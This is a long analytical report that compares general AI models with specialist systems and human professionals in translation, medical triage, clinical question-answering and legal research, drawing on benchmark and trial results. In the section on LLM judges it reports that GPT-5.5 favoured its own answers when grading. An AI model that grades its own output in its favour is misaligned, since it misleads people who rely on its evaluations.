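A company that replaced iFlytek with GLM-5.3 would raise its TransRubric average over four groups of benchmarks from 73.3 to 84.2. But its TransRubric score in the minority languages would fall by 5.4 points, and its GEMBA score there by 3.4. Premise 1 holds here, although the average doesn't reflect it. Replacing iFlytek with Kimi K3.1 Pro in thinking mode would improve every score in the table. The loss therefore depends on which general model the company chooses, and a test in Tibetan or Uyghur could help the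 company avoid it.

The two measures, TransRubric and GEMBA, give some conflicting results. In these languages, thinking mode raises Kimi's TransRubric score by 14 points but slightly lowers its GEMBA score. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Hy-MT3 by almost 7 points on TransRubric, but the two tie on GEMBA. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two models that produce the TransRubric scores, also has the highest average TransRubric score in thinking mode. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on GEMBA.

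Tencent's own comparison of TransRubric with ten human annotators covered only Chinese and English. It matched the experts' preferences on 59.9% of translation pairs, above the human average of 54.7%, but that does not show it can grade Tibetan. A gap of a few points in the last column is therefore weak evidence. The large gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol is more credible because it appears on both measures.

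Even the table's lower-resource languages are far from the rarest. All 64 belong to FLORES-200, a public test collection, so people have already produced test translations in them. WMT (2026) also announced translation from English into Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin, the last two of which are spoken in Italy. Tencent excluded only these three from its WMT26 scores. Its results therefore don't conflict with Meta's, which cover many more languages and a weaker general model.

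### What human graders found

Human grading can be used to check the automatic scores and to compare models with professional translators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 competition, in which professional annotators for most language pairs marked the errors in each passage and then scored it out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model running in thinking mode, reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs, while human translations reached it in six of the 15 that included them.

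Shy-hunyuan-MT was the strongest competitor in the category for smaller open models. These scores are for translation from English:

| Into | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 70.3 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 1.7 |
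| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4.8 |

How common a language is does not reliably predict whether a human translator beats the models. The human led in Japanese, which has plenty of text, and lost narrowly to Gemini in Bhojpuri, which has little. Icelandic better fits the usual expectation that models do worse in less common languages, with Gemini almost 10 points behind the human. The scores can show where a person beat a model on a particular test, but they aren't directly comparable between languages because the graders differed.

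Graders disagree widely about Maasai translations, and even the human translation scored below 10, so Gemini's lead of 0.2 points is no reason to prefer it to a translator. Kocmi and colleagues judge machine translation into Maasai largely unusable and note that systems often wrote Swahili instead.

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language except Bhojpuri, but human graders gave it 3.2 in Egyptian Arabic. Like many systems, it probably wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. GPT-4.1, another general model, scored 77.0, almost as high as the human translator, so a buyer could have avoided most of the loss by choosing a different general model.

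The human translations were also an imperfect standard, because professionals produced them but not necessarily with the revision that a sworn or published translation receives. Kocmi and colleagues add that the scores may reflect graders' preferences in style or vocabulary. The results therefore show that a general model often beats one professional's ordinary work, but not that it beats careful work checked by a second professional.

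Human translators did better in the 2026 results. Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the human grades for 44 systems across 16 language pairs and found that human translation from scratch came first. Post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, came eighth when every graded passage counted equally and second when every document did. The weighting matters because each spoken recording had only one passage, while a software document could have as many as 37.

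The evidence for this lead is limited, because human translations appeared in only six of the 16 language pairs and graders saw different passages for different systems. WMT had announced in advance that many pairs would have no human translation. There was none for Armenian, Belarusian or Kazakh, where a comparison with a professional would be especially informative, so the results can't show whether a general model has caught up with translators in those languages.

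An LLM judge ranked the same kinds of human translation very differently, giving post-edited translations the best average rank, 1.3, and translations from scratch an average of 13.3. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports this ranking, made before any human grades were available, and offers two possible explanations. The post-edited translations may have been more polished, or the judge may have scored translations that stay close to the original sentence structure too high and freer ones too low. Kanojia and colleagues' results make the second explanation more likely. A company that relied on the judge could conclude that a dozen systems were better than a translator whose work people preferred.

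The human grades are also evidence against some specialist models. When the selection software of Kanojia and colleagues chose a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, its output scored within about 2 points of each of the six strongest competitors, but when it chose one from a smaller open model, its output scored 14 to 17 points below theirs on the same passages. Most of those open-model translations came from TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5, both dedicated translation models. The automatic metric had rated TranslateGemma above GPT-5.5 and Gemini. These specialists are probably much smaller than the general models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, but buyers do face a choice between the two kinds of model.

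### Texts in which an error can injure someone

The competitions provide little evidence of how well models translate medical or legal texts. Kocmi and colleagues explain that they chose subjects that graders could judge without specialist knowledge, such as news, social media and fiction. This made the competition practical, but a model that translates news well may still confuse two drugs in a medical text.

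Older studies of hospital texts give some idea of the risk. In 2019, Elaine Khoong and colleagues checked Google Translate on 647 sentences from 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones had errors that could cause significant harm.

Those rates are per sentence, but a patient needs the whole document to be safe. Each set had about 6.5 sentences. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one potentially harmful error in a set would be 1 − 0.98^6.5, or about 12%, in Spanish and 1 − 0.92^6.5, or about 42%, in Chinese. Errors probably cluster in difficult documents, which would make these figures too high, but a document is still much less likely to be safe than a single sentence.

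The risk also varies by language. In 2021, Breena Taira and colleagues found that Google Translate preserved the meaning of common emergency department instructions 94% of the time in Spanish and 55% in Armenian. In 2024, Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on discharge instructions for children. The tools did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. They did worse in Haitian Creole, and their errors there were more likely to be clinically harmful.

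All three studies tested systems that are now out of date. Armenian translation in particular has improved. Kanojia and colleagues submitted Armenian translations to the 2026 competition, nearly all by GPT-5.5 or Gemini. These averaged 81 out of 100, about level with the strongest competitors. The texts were not medical, so the scores can't show how often a current model would get a dose wrong.

General translation scores also give too little weight to dangerous errors. Graders at WMT26 marked each error as minor or major. Kanojia and colleagues used a finer scheme in their automatic analysis, counting a minor error as 1, a major one as 5 and a critical one as 10. Even under that scheme, a mistranslated dose that is ten times too high counts the same as ten minor style errors. A hospital should weight dangerous errors far more heavily, based on what the patient might do after reading the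 sentence.

Omissions are especially dangerous because the remaining text can still read well. If a translation leaves out "do not take with alcohol", the patient sees nothing odd to ask about. Tencent analysed 5,000 samples of real-world material from ten subject areas and found that Hy-MT2 had left out or added something in 21.2% of them. Hy-MT3 reduced that share by 74%, to about 5.5%. However, these figures depend on an LLM judge to find the errors, and most real-world omissions will matter less than a missing warning.

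Asylum interviews, court hearings and emergency calls begin as speech, which adds another source of error. Speech was the hardest material at WMT25, probably because systems often worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. In Estonian, the best system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. If a transcript changes the year in which someone fled, even a perfect translation will repeat the wrong year, and the applicant may appear to have changed their story. An interpreter who is present can ask the person to repeat the year. None of these competitions tested asylum or court proceedings, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well systems would translate them.

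One advantage of general models for critical texts is that they follow instructions well. A hospital or court may need the same approved translation of a term every time. In Cohere's test of how well systems followed a supplied glossary, the general models Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3 scored 92.1 and 91.2. Cohere's own specialist model scored 89.7, DeepL 47.8 and Google Translate 38.1. Part of the difference may come from how each product accepts a glossary, but a hospital with a good list of terms could get worse translations from a translation service than from a general model.

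### Where premise 1 holds in translation

When general models are compared with specialist models and commercial services, premise 1 is mostly false for common languages. The same holds for the hundred or so languages in Tencent's tests if the buyer uses one of the strongest general models in thinking mode. The premise can be true for a cheaper model, or for a strong one that is weak in particular languages, as GLM-5.3 is in China's minority languages. For the many hundreds of languages beyond those tests, specialists are probably still better at writing in them. Meta's results support this, but a comparison with the newest general models could overturn it.

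Professional translators are harder to replace without loss. General models matched or beat them in most of the 2025 language pairs, including some less common ones, but human translators were clearly better in Icelandic and Estonian. The 2025 evidence makes premise 1 hard to defend for ordinary texts in Chinese or Russian, although the 2026 grades are a reason not to extend that judgement to every common language. In languages such as Maasai, where systems can barely write a usable sentence, a competent human translator is far better, even if the competition failed to measure the difference.

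For critical texts, whether a general model can replace human translators depends on the whole translation process as well as the language. A general model may already be as safe as a single translator for Spanish discharge instructions, and it is better than giving a patient instructions in a language they can't read. It is much less likely to match a qualified translator and a second reviewer in Haitian Creole. An organisation that wants to replace that pair needs to test the model on its own documents and count the errors that could hurt someone, because a high score on news articles doesn't show how often the model makes such errors.

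## Medical triage and clinical questions

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the person needs, such as a routine appointment for a heart attack. Over-triage is the opposite, such as an ambulance for a cold. Nurses, telephone lines and symptom checkers, which are programs that suggest a level of care based on a person's symptoms, have long done this work. Many people now ask a general model instead. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using its consumer tool ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch in January 2026.

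Over-triage wastes money and crowds emergency departments, but under-triage can kill a patient. Emergencies are a small share of the questions people ask, so they have little effect on average accuracy. A system that rarely sends anyone to hospital can outscore a more cautious one by avoiding false alarms, even if it misses half of the emergencies.

### Errors by level of urgency

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's tool over three days in January. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone had offered misleading reassurance or alarm. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, and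 960 answers.

Three doctors had set the right level of urgency using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted only one level:

| Right advice | Vignettes | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

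Errors in the least urgent cases were fairly harmless. When patients could have stayed at home, the tool mostly recommended booking an appointment and never recommended going to an emergency department. In emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two for 33 of 64 patients (52%). Overall accuracy on these vignettes was 66%, and getting every emergency right would have raised it only to 73%. The effect would be even smaller in everyday use, where emergencies are rarer.

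The 52% figure that attracted wide attention comes from two conditions. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, accounted for the other five. The researchers also tested stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery, and found no under-triage in 128 answers. Including them lowers the rate to 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the tool fails in real emergencies, because the researchers chose the conditions and repeated each one many times.

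The tool recognised textbook emergencies but did worse when the danger lay in how the condition was developing. In one asthma answer, it identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Some failures would have been very hard for users to predict. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a suicide helpline. For one patient who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history. It appeared in none when the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

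### How the answer format changes the score

In the test, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these constraints affected the results. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they gave the same 60 vignettes to six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote the vignettes as a patient might phrase them, without changing the facts.

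| | Original prompt, letter answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | 81.8% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Under-triage, four emergency vignettes | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

With the same patient wording, under-triage was 21% when the models answered with a letter and 50% when they answered in free text. But every free-text answer that counted as under-triage advised the patient to get care that day. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. LLM judges had to assign this advice to one of the four triage levels, and often chose "within 24–48 hours".

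The effect can also go the other way. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers rated most of them safe and, contrary to the original test, did not think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. This was one doctor and a small sample, but it casts further doubt on the 52% figure. Still, advice that depends on a glucose reading works only if the patient has a meter and acts on the result, and neither study followed the conversation that far. The models also did worse without test results, which most people asking from home don't have. They chose an acceptable level in 72.6% of free answers without results, compared with 84.7% with them.

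Newer models vary a lot in how often they under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 answers from each of three models to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. The rates were higher among the 50 high-risk cases, at 8%, 16% and 22%, partly because the scale allows more ways to underestimate a serious case than a mild one. Still, the choice of general model could matter a great deal for a patient who is struggling to breathe.

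### Nurses, symptom checkers and expert doctors

A model's error rate means little without the error rate of whatever it replaces. In 2025, Marvin Kopka and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of advice on whether and where to seek care. Symptom checkers were right in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, language models in 57.8% to 76.0%, and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. The studies used different cases, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable. But symptom checkers vary so much that replacing one with a general model could make the advice much more accurate or much less accurate.

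How AI compares with professionals also depends on the model. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* reports ratings for about 1,500 children in emergency care. Nurses agreed with the physicians' urgency rating for 53.1% of the children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. By this measure, a hospital would gain by replacing nurses' ratings with ChatGPT 4o's but lose by using Grok 3's. The measure treats the physician as correct whenever a nurse disagrees, and it leaves out other parts of a triage nurse's job, such as noticing that a child in the waiting room has got worse.

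Local rules can give a small specialist model an advantage. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained to sort patients' requests at one hospital. It did better than two far larger models, one general and one medical. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was lopsided, because neither larger model had trained on the hospital's data. The model also sorted requests by administrative category, such as repeat prescriptions, rather than by urgency. But a hospital's own rules may never appear in a general model's training text.

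Experienced doctors are harder to match. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI did worse than expert doctors, though there was no detectable difference between AI and doctors overall. Of those studies, 76% were at high risk of bias. In *LiveClin* (2026), chief physicians beat every model on a sample of 100 cases. GPT-5 and o3 scored slightly above attending physicians, who rank below chief physicians, and the other models did worse. Those models are no longer current, so today's gap may be smaller. Even so, a model that could replace an average doctor might not be good enough to replace the consultant who sees the difficult cases.

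### What the public gets right with a chatbot

Most of these tests give the model a complete description of the case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well models help when ordinary people have to describe the case themselves. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and which of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, was needed. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

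| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The chatbots gave no benefit, although the models' results on their own would have suggested a large one.

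Information was lost in both directions between users and models. On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they worked alone. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users' choices were also only slightly better than a random pick from the models' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with 39% of those on users' final lists.

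Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without real users did not predict these problems. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions where the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results. A hospital could therefore test a chatbot thoroughly and still miss a failure that appears only when real patients use it.

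All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free-form answers included at least one direct question to the patient. Only a study with people can show whether patients would give useful replies.

Doctors also don't get the full benefit of a model's competence. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, describes a trial that randomly assigned doctors to GPT-5.4, conventional resources or a tool of their choice. Those assigned to GPT-5.4 did better on a test of safe decisions, but they often ignored its good advice, so they improved less than they could have.

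### Two studies of OpenEvidence

Doctors can look things up by asking a general model or a product made for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. These two products base their answers on medical literature, guidelines or expert summaries. In June 2026, two studies compared clinical products with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published theirs in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. They used 500 exam-style questions from a set called MedQA and 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released along with scoring criteria. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores:

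| | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Peer reviewers worried that general models had trained on the answers to these public questions. The researchers responded by adding 100 real questions from doctors (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Three clinicians from a panel of twelve graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did best, and the clinical products did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

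Both vendors objected to the paper. OpenEvidence repeated the complaint about leaked answers and asked the journal to retract it. The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had refused the researchers' request for access to its system for a competing in-house product. Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, criticised the paper for using a small sample that others could not reproduce and for lacking a rigorous clinical standard. Eric Oermann, the paper's senior author, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required.

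The complaint about leaked answers is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench, but it doesn't explain the result on the 100 doctors' questions, which had never been public. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed found that part most convincing, though one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi, thought its overall ratings would favour general models because they write more fluently.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week in June. They recruited 149 practising physicians to compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The physicians judged answers to questions in their own specialty and did not know which system had written each answer.

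The main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, this was +24.7 percentage points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

Both answers in a pair may be correct, or both may be dangerous, so a win difference of 24.7 points doesn't mean that OpenEvidence was right 24.7 points more often. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with Claude, they judged OpenEvidence more accurate 38.1% of the time and otherwise saw no difference or preferred Claude. The study is good evidence of which answers physicians preferred, but it can't show how often following one would harm a patient.

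### Why the results conflict

In each study, the real questions came from users of the kind of system that did better. The NYU doctors had asked theirs of an in-house version of GPT, while the questions in the Feng study came from OpenEvidence's own users. According to Palmer, the NYU questions tended to be short and the OpenEvidence questions were much longer. Doctors may also use different tools for different work. Adam Rodman, a regular user, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. If other doctors do the same, each product's records contain many questions that users already expected it to handle well.

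The NYU and Feng studies both drew questions from HealthBench, so the source of the questions can't easily explain their conflicting results. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored about 14 to 25 points below the general models. In the Feng study, physicians preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy, with a win difference of 14.1 points. The samples and model versions differed, but the grading probably mattered more. Language models graded the NYU answers against HealthBench's criteria, which set out in advance what a good answer should contain. The physicians in the Feng study used their own judgement to compare two answers directly.

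Physicians have biases too, and seem to favour longer answers. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which may explain part of its low score. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length doesn't explain its lead over them. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on quality of sources, but that version of the test hid the citations, so physicians were judging how the text described its sources. The results were similar for a smaller group who could see the citations.

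*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,979 of OpenEvidence's citations and found no confirmed fabrications. It did not test whether the references supported the answers.

The two groups of graders also differed. The NYU panel had twelve clinicians from one institution, who scored each answer separately. The Feng study had many more graders, from 36 states, but only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the survey. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still led among those without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

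Both sides had something to gain from the results. NYU was developing its own clinical model. OpenEvidence approached Feng and colleagues three days after the NYU paper appeared, supplied the questions, sent out the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues had no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and published the questions and ratings. These facts make manipulation of the analysis unlikely, but the safeguards can't correct for a set of questions that favors one product.

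The evidence does not support ranking general models above or below clinical products overall. A hospital that wants to replace a clinical product with a general model would learn more from a blinded comparison of the two on its own doctors' questions. The comparison should include questions the doctors currently ask elsewhere or don't ask at all, because they will use a new tool for different questions.

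### Why LLM judges disagreed with the physicians

Feng and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude to judge the same pairs of answers. The LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the other three systems differently. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, two rankings of the four systems put 3 × (1 + tau) of the six pairs of systems in the same order.

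| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the same order as the physicians' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 of 6 |
| All three models combined | −0.067 | 2.8 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 of 6 |

A random ordering would match three of the six pairs on average. GPT-5.5 did worse, largely because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy, where physicians had ranked it last. Combining the three judges did not solve the problem.

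The low tau values somewhat overstate the disagreement. With only four systems, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.667. Physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally for accuracy, so a judge that reversed those two would lose a third of a point over a difference that may be due to chance. Physicians also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities, and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to check.

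LLM judges do better with narrower questions. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians broke each expected answer into separate points, and an automated grader checked whether a response met each one. Over 1,296 decisions, the grader matched the majority of three physicians at least as well as individual physicians matched their colleagues (0.930 against 0.904 on a scale up to 1). Both the grader and the physicians were least reliable at judging whether a model had applied evidence correctly to the patient. A hospital could therefore use an LLM judge to check whether an answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction, but it should be wary of letting one decide which product gives better advice.

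### Severe errors and weak subjects

Preferences can also hide the errors that matter most. Palmer reports on NOHARM, a test by the research network ARISE that uses questions from real consultations sent to specialists. Four clinical products, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, while general models made them in 8.9% to 24.6%. Even the best general model made severe errors about 1.6 times as often as the worst clinical product. Most of these errors were critical recommendations left out of the answer, and a reader who doesn't already know the right treatment is unlikely to notice that they are missing.

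This is the strongest evidence here for premise 1 when a plain chatbot replaces a clinical product. It is also more independent than either study of OpenEvidence, although it covers only companies that agreed to give ARISE access, and UpToDate was not among them. It compares whole products, so it can't show whether the advantage comes from retrieval, instructions or the underlying model.

A model's ranking can depend heavily on the task. Zhao and colleagues tested ten models on Chinese-language material. All ten answered at least 97.5% of questions about clinical guidelines correctly, so a buyer who tested only guideline knowledge would have seen almost no difference between them. In scenarios that stated the clinical question, scores ranged from 0.292 to 0.658 out of 1, and OpenEvidence came seventh. When the models received a laboratory report and had to identify the problem without being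 given a question, scores ranged from 0.182 to 0.447, and OpenEvidence came first.

Scores also varied widely between subjects. In obstetrics and gynaecology, Baichuan-M4, a model developed for medicine, scored 0.533, while the other nine models scored between 0.124 and 0.262. But Baichuan-M4 scored lowest of the ten at making recommendations from laboratory reports.

Other tests of medical models gave mixed results, as did the earlier comparison on medical jargon. In *PsychiatryBench*, the medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.2%. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders but scored 81.7% on treatment plans, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, medical models other than MedGemma did no better than several general ones, though the models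 also differed in age and size. Medical models have a clearer advantage in cost. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma's smallest version had about one five-hundredth the computing cost of the most expensive model in the comparison. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently outperform general ones in everyday practice.

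### Rare diseases

Rare diseases are a tail domain because each one has few patients, few medical records and few cases in any test. Researchers have often tested models on published case reports, which are tidier than real records because somebody has already selected the relevant details. Diagnostic codes are an unreliable way to find real patients because many rare diseases don't have their own code.

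The 2026 benchmark *MIMIC-RD* identified rare diseases in the text of hospital records, and four medical annotators checked them. On records from 145 patients, leading models did poorly at suggesting the right disease. Hospital records are a more realistic test than case reports, but 145 patients can cover only a small fraction of the thousands of known rare diseases.

A general model that scores poorly on rare diseases may still do no worse than the doctor it replaces. A family doctor may never have seen the disease, and a model that suggests it even occasionally could shorten the search for a diagnosis. A geneticist who sees such patients every week is a much stronger alternative to the model. The model may therefore be a useful addition in a family practice but a poor replacement in a specialist clinic.

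Zhao and colleagues found an average score of 0.023 out of 1 on autoimmune diseases, many of which are uncommon. Such a low score is a good reason to investigate further, but it came from only six cases, too few to reliably estimate how models would perform on other patients with these diseases.

### Evidence from patients

None of these studies measured whether patients ended up healthier. Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves outcomes. Palmer notes that many researchers consider a collaboration between OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan health system, a strong example of research on real outcomes, but industry funding raises concerns about conflicts of interest there too.

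The evidence is much stronger for a narrow system that helps radiologists read mammograms. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the other group, software estimated the risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only high-risk scans went to two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

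The researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next, which include those the radiologists missed. These were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. A missed cancer that grows will usually be discovered eventually, and the researchers followed the women long enough to count it, so this outcome doesn't depend on a vignette's wording or a grader's preference.

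Fewer than two women in 1,000 had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, so even a trial of this size had too few such cases to compare the groups reliably for any uncommon type of tumour. Radiologists also remained involved throughout, so the results support giving them this software but don't show what would happen without them.

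## Legal research and drafting

Lawyers can now use either a general model or a legal product to research the law and to draft contracts and court filings. The legal products often run on a general model and add retrieval from a collection of cases and statutes. The evidence on research is much better than the evidence on drafting, partly because a research question is easier to grade, while a faulty clause in a contract can go unnoticed for years.

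### What a contract needs besides good prose

A legal statement can be true in one place and false in another. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a statement is reliable only if the cited source supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. A contract also has to work when the deal goes wrong, and some of its clauses are needed only then.

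Suppose a food distributor in Sacramento hires a sales manager in 2026 and asks a general model to draft the contract. The draft bars the manager from working for a competing distributor within 30 miles for one year after leaving. The clause is clear and modest, but it is void in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that stops someone from working in a lawful trade, and in 2008 the state's supreme court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions. Since 2024, employees have also been able to sue employers who put such a clause in a contract. A court in Florida might well enforce the same clause to protect the employer's customer relationships.

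The distributor learns that the clause is worthless only in 2029, when the manager joins a rival across town. It may then owe the manager damages and legal fees for trying to enforce the clause. A competent California lawyer would have left the clause out and protected the company's trade secrets in other ways.

A leading model would probably avoid this mistake, because lawyers often write about California's rule. Local rules that few people write about are a bigger risk. The ABA Journal reports a warning that AI tools may cite case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso, though both are in Texas. The Australian law firm Allens found language models particularly useful for research in areas of law that are well understood and similar across countries.

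The delay also lets a mistake spread to more contracts. Suppose the distributor signs 20 of these contracts at the start of each year, and each has a 1% chance per year of leading to a dispute over the clause. After two years, the contracts have been in force for a total of 60 contract-years, so the chance that no dispute has occurred is 0.99^60, or about 55%. By then 40 employees have the faulty clause. If there is a dispute, the parties may settle privately, and whoever drafted the contract may never hear of it. Contracts are therefore credence goods, and a test of drafting has to rely on experts who can find the fault by reading the contract.

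### Invented law from 2024 to 2026

Early language models often made up cases or misstated what real ones had decided, errors that researchers call hallucinations. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the hallucination rates from that study as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. The models made more errors about lower courts and less prominent cases, which fits the earlier evidence on rare facts.

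Sellers of legal products said retrieval would prevent hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The tools still invented or misdescribed authority in 17% to 33% of their answers, though they did better than GPT-4. A lawyer who switched from them to the plain chatbot would have lost some reliability.

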